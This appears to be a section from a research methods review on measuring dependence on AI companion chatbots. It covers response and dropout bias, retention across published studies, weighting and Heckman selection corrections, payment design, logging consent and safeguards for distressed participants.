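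When someone ignores a prompt because they are absorbed in a chat, their urge to chat affects whether researchers learn about that urge. Studies often allow half an hour for an answer, so a long chat can outlast the window. In an invented example, User H receives 35 prompts a week and rates the urge to chat from 0 to 10. H's urge is always 8 during chats and 2 at other times.

| | Week 1 | Week 5 |
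|---|---|---|
| Prompts outside chats | 28, all answered | 21, all answered |
| Prompts during chats | 7, of which 2 answered | 14, of which 2 answered |
| Compliance | 86% | 66% |
| True average urge | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Average of H's answers | 2.4 | 2.5 |

H's average urge rises by 1.2 points, but the average in H's answers rises by only 0.1. The drop in compliance is the clearest sign of trouble, though people who are bored with the study also answer fewer prompts.

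The bias can also go the other way. Many people chat on the same phone that delivers the prompts, so they may notice a prompt sooner during a chat than when the phone is in a bag. Their answers would then overrepresent moments when the urge to chat is strong.

A usage log can help because it shows which prompts arrived during a chat. Researchers could average H's answers separately for chats and other times, then weight each average by the number of prompts sent in those periods. For week 5, this gives (14 × 8 + 21 × 2) / 35 = 4.4, which is correct. But the chat average comes from only two answers to 14 prompts. If H had answered only during the dullest chats, the estimate would still be too low.

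Researchers can also make prompts easier to answer. For *Participation and Power*, Oguine, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) interviewed six members of a research team that had used a 30-day diary app with adolescent twins. The team said that automatic reminders and a display of earnings helped keep the teenagers involved. Staff had found that sending text messages was much more work, and most of the messages went unanswered.

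These are staff impressions, and the study did not compare response rates with and without each feature. It's also unclear what the teenagers saw, because the version of the app used in this study no longer displayed total earnings. Oguine and colleagues cite earlier research in which compliance among young people depended on the timing of prompts, the length of the study and how well it fitted their daily lives. Prompts are hard to time for teenagers who use companions, because schools may ban phones during lessons and a prompt at midnight could wake them.

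### How many people finish

The table compares retention in studies described earlier. "Started" is the number of people reported at entry, and "finished" is the number who completed the final stage or met the study's rules for completion.

| Study | Participants | Length | Started | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, daily chats | General public | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 1,820 | 90% |
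| Kirk and colleagues, one session | General public | About a month | 1,506 | 1,303 | 87% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | People assigned Replika or word games | 3 weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| *How AI Companionship Develops* | Companion users | 4 weekly chats | 110 | 84 | 76% |
| Folk and Dunn | General public | 12 months | 2,149 | 979 | 46% |
| Fang and colleagues | People assigned ChatGPT | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 981 | 39% |
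| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | About 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |
| Deng and colleagues | Role-play users | 2 weeks | Not given | 102 | Unknown |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kirk and colleagues removed people who failed attention or engagement checks before assigning the rest to a chatbot. They allowed one missed session a week, and 78.6% of their participants missed none.

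Fang and colleagues were much stricter, excluding people who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent fewer than ten messages per session on average or took more than 72 hours to complete a required survey after receiving it. The 1,558 people missing from their final sample may therefore include many who never chose to leave. The three-day rule is a particular problem for research on dependence because someone who avoided ChatGPT for three days, worried about using it too much, would have looked like a careless participant.

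Deng and colleagues paid A$40 to people who completed the full two weeks and A$30 to those who completed at least six days. Paying for partial participation makes it more likely that the 102 complete records came from a larger group.

Zhang and colleagues lost participants mainly because they could no longer contact them. By the time of the follow-up, 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. About 478 could still be reached, and 439 of them, roughly 92%, returned. The low retention is therefore a poor measure of Character.AI users' willingness to answer again after a year. Researchers could avoid much of this loss by asking participants for a second contact method at the start.

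### The direction of the bias

Suppose 1,000 people enter a study and 100 of them become dependent. The table shows what the researchers would find under two invented patterns of dropout.

| Who leaves more often | Dependent people who finish | Others who finish | Dependence among finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent people | 60 of 100 | 765 of 900 | 60 / 825 = 7.3% |
| Everyone else | 95 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 95 / 725 = 13.1% |

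Dependent people might drop out more often than others because they're ashamed, because they want to delete everything connected with the AI, or because prompts interrupt their chats. In a study that provides the chatbot, they might instead stay to keep using it, while people who don't care about it get bored and leave.

Overall retention doesn't show which pattern occurred. It's 82.5% in the first row and 72.5% in the second, and neither figure would look unusual in the retention table. Without information about the people who left, the researchers in the first case know only that the true rate is between 6% (if nobody who left was dependent) and 23.5% (if all 175 were).

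Dropout from the Character.AI follow-up could have biased the sample in either direction. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of interaction intensity at the start. If intensive users are more often dependent, the follow-up missed some of the most relevant people. But the odds were also about 27% lower for each standard deviation of well-being, which would leave a less happy sample. The strongest predictor was the number of previously approved tasks on Prolific, which has no obvious connection to chatbots. Each standard deviation of approved tasks doubled the odds of returning.

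Random assignment reduces the problem for comparisons between groups, but only if dropout affects the groups in the same way. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in how many people left each version of their chatbot. But equal numbers could have left for different reasons, such as getting too attached to a warm version or being bored by a cold one. About 9% of those who began the daily chats left before the end, which is enough to distort a difference of a few percentage points between groups, such as the one in the study's dependency profile.

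### Correcting for people who left

Weighting lets people who finished a study stand in for similar people who dropped out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants are very lonely, and half of those 200 finish, compared with 80% of the other 800. Each lonely finisher then counts as two people, and each other finisher counts as 1.25.

| | Entrants | Finishers | Dependent finishers | Weight | Weighted cases |
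|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lonely | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Others | 800 | 640 | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 62 | | 100 |

Weighting raises the estimated rate of dependence from 8.4% (62 out of 740) to 10%. This correction assumes that lonely people who left were no more likely to be dependent than lonely people who stayed. If half of the lonely dropouts were dependent instead of 30%, the true rate would be 12%. Weighting works best when researchers measure the reasons for leaving before people leave, so the first questionnaire should ask about shame, previous attempts to quit and how burdensome the study seems.

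Zhang and colleagues used a selection model, developed by the economist James Heckman, which tries to account for reasons that nobody measured. It has two equations:

tendency to return = measured traits at the start + *u*

later chatbot use = measured traits at the start + *v*

The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects returning and chatbot use. If they're related, returners differ from dropouts even when their measured traits are the same. The model estimates the average *u* of a returner from that person's predicted chance of returning:

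λ = φ(*s*) / Φ(*s*)

Φ(*s*) is the predicted chance of returning, *s* is the matching point on a standard normal curve, and φ(*s*) is the curve's height at that point. Someone with a 90% chance of returning has a λ of about 0.2. Someone who returned despite a 37% chance has a λ of about 1.0, because something unmeasured probably encouraged them. If such people also use chatbots more than their other traits predict, the model adjusts for it.

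In the main analyses of later engagement, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on returning and those on engagement ranged from 0.29 to 0.37. If the model is right, people who didn't return were less engaged with chatbots than returners who had given similar answers at the start.

The model assumes that *u* and *v* follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. It also works much better with a trait that affects whether people return but isn't otherwise connected to the outcome. The number of approved Prolific tasks could be such a trait, since Zhang and colleagues used it to predict returning and left it out of the equations for engagement and well-being. But people who complete many online surveys may also spend more time alone at home, in which case the number would be connected to both engagement and well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction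 can't remove all bias from unmeasured causes.

Contacting some of the people who left relies less on such assumptions. In the first dropout pattern above, 175 people left, 40 of whom were dependent. If researchers chose 50 of the 175 at random and interviewed them all, they would expect to find about 11 dependent people and could estimate the rate of dependence among all 1,000 entrants to within about two percentage points. Not everyone would agree to an interview, so it should be short, well paid and possible by phone or text.

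### Keeping people in the study

Researchers can lose fewer people by asking less of them, for example by sending five prompts a day for only one week in every eight. This adds up to about 230 prompts a year, compared with 1,825 with daily prompting. But short episodes can fall between the active weeks. A three-week episode that starts at a random time has about a 50% chance of missing them entirely. Each break also gives people a natural point to leave, so researchers still need to check whether those who skip the next round differ from those who return.

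Payment helps too, but what researchers pay for affects who stays. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the whole study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks. A large payment at the end encourages people to finish, but someone who has missed too much to qualify for it has no financial reason to continue. Payment that depends on chatting encourages people to keep using a chatbot they would rather give up. An onset study should pay the same for "I didn't use any AI today" as for an answer about a two-hour chat, and let people keep what they've earned if they withdraw.

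Usage logging can continue after people stop answering. Suppose two participants stop answering in week 6, and one hardly opens the app again while the other starts chatting for three hours a night. The logs can help researchers decide whom to contact first, but they can't replace the missing answers, because use and need don't always change together.

Researchers must get permission at the start to keep logging after a participant stops answering prompts. Participants who ignore prompts may just be busy, but if they say they want to withdraw, they have ended their consent and researchers should stop collecting data. A clear rule would be to continue the log for four weeks after the last answer, remind participants that it's still running and let them turn it off with one tap.

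### Consent and distress

Chat records can be very private, and asking for them may put off the people with the most personal conversations. Researchers could let participants choose whether to answer prompts only, also share the times of their chats, or share the text as well. They could then compare prompt answers across these groups. Participants also need to know who will read the text. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, OpenAI staff removed identifying information from conversations before passing them to MIT.

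Frequent questions also create a duty to respond when the answers suggest that someone is in danger. Existing studies used several safeguards:

- Fang and colleagues gave participants mental health resources in the consent form and after every survey. They also monitored daily use and found no extreme cases.
- Kirk and colleagues added a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems.
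- Deng and colleagues had a clinical psychologist on the team. They reported no crises, though they had excluded people with a diagnosis.

Limits on chatting time and reports of harm can both miss someone who is becoming dependent. A person might chat for only 20 minutes and cry afterwards, and someone who loves the chatbot has no reason to report it as harmful. The prompts could reveal the distress, but only if somebody reads the answers in time. The team that Oguine and colleagues interviewed had staff on call to check for signs of suicide risk, which often appeared in open-ended answers.

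Responding to safety concerns takes a lot of work in a large study. If 1,000 people answer four prompts a day and one answer in 2,000 raises a concern, staff have to deal with an average of two cases a day, including on weekends and sometimes in the middle of the night. Researchers should state in the consent form how soon someone will read the answers. If an answer mentions suicide, the survey should immediately show a crisis line, and trained staff should call the participant within a stated time.

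A gradual rise in dependence needs a milder response, since most alarms it triggers would probably be false. Researchers could show participants their own ratings and offer a conversation with a clinician, without telling them they have a problem.

Helping participants may prevent some of the dependence that the study is meant to observe. Researchers should record when they intervened and analyse answers from before and after that date separately. If they stop the prompts for someone's safety, they should still invite that person to the later interviews, because removing such participants from the study would make dependence look less common than it was.
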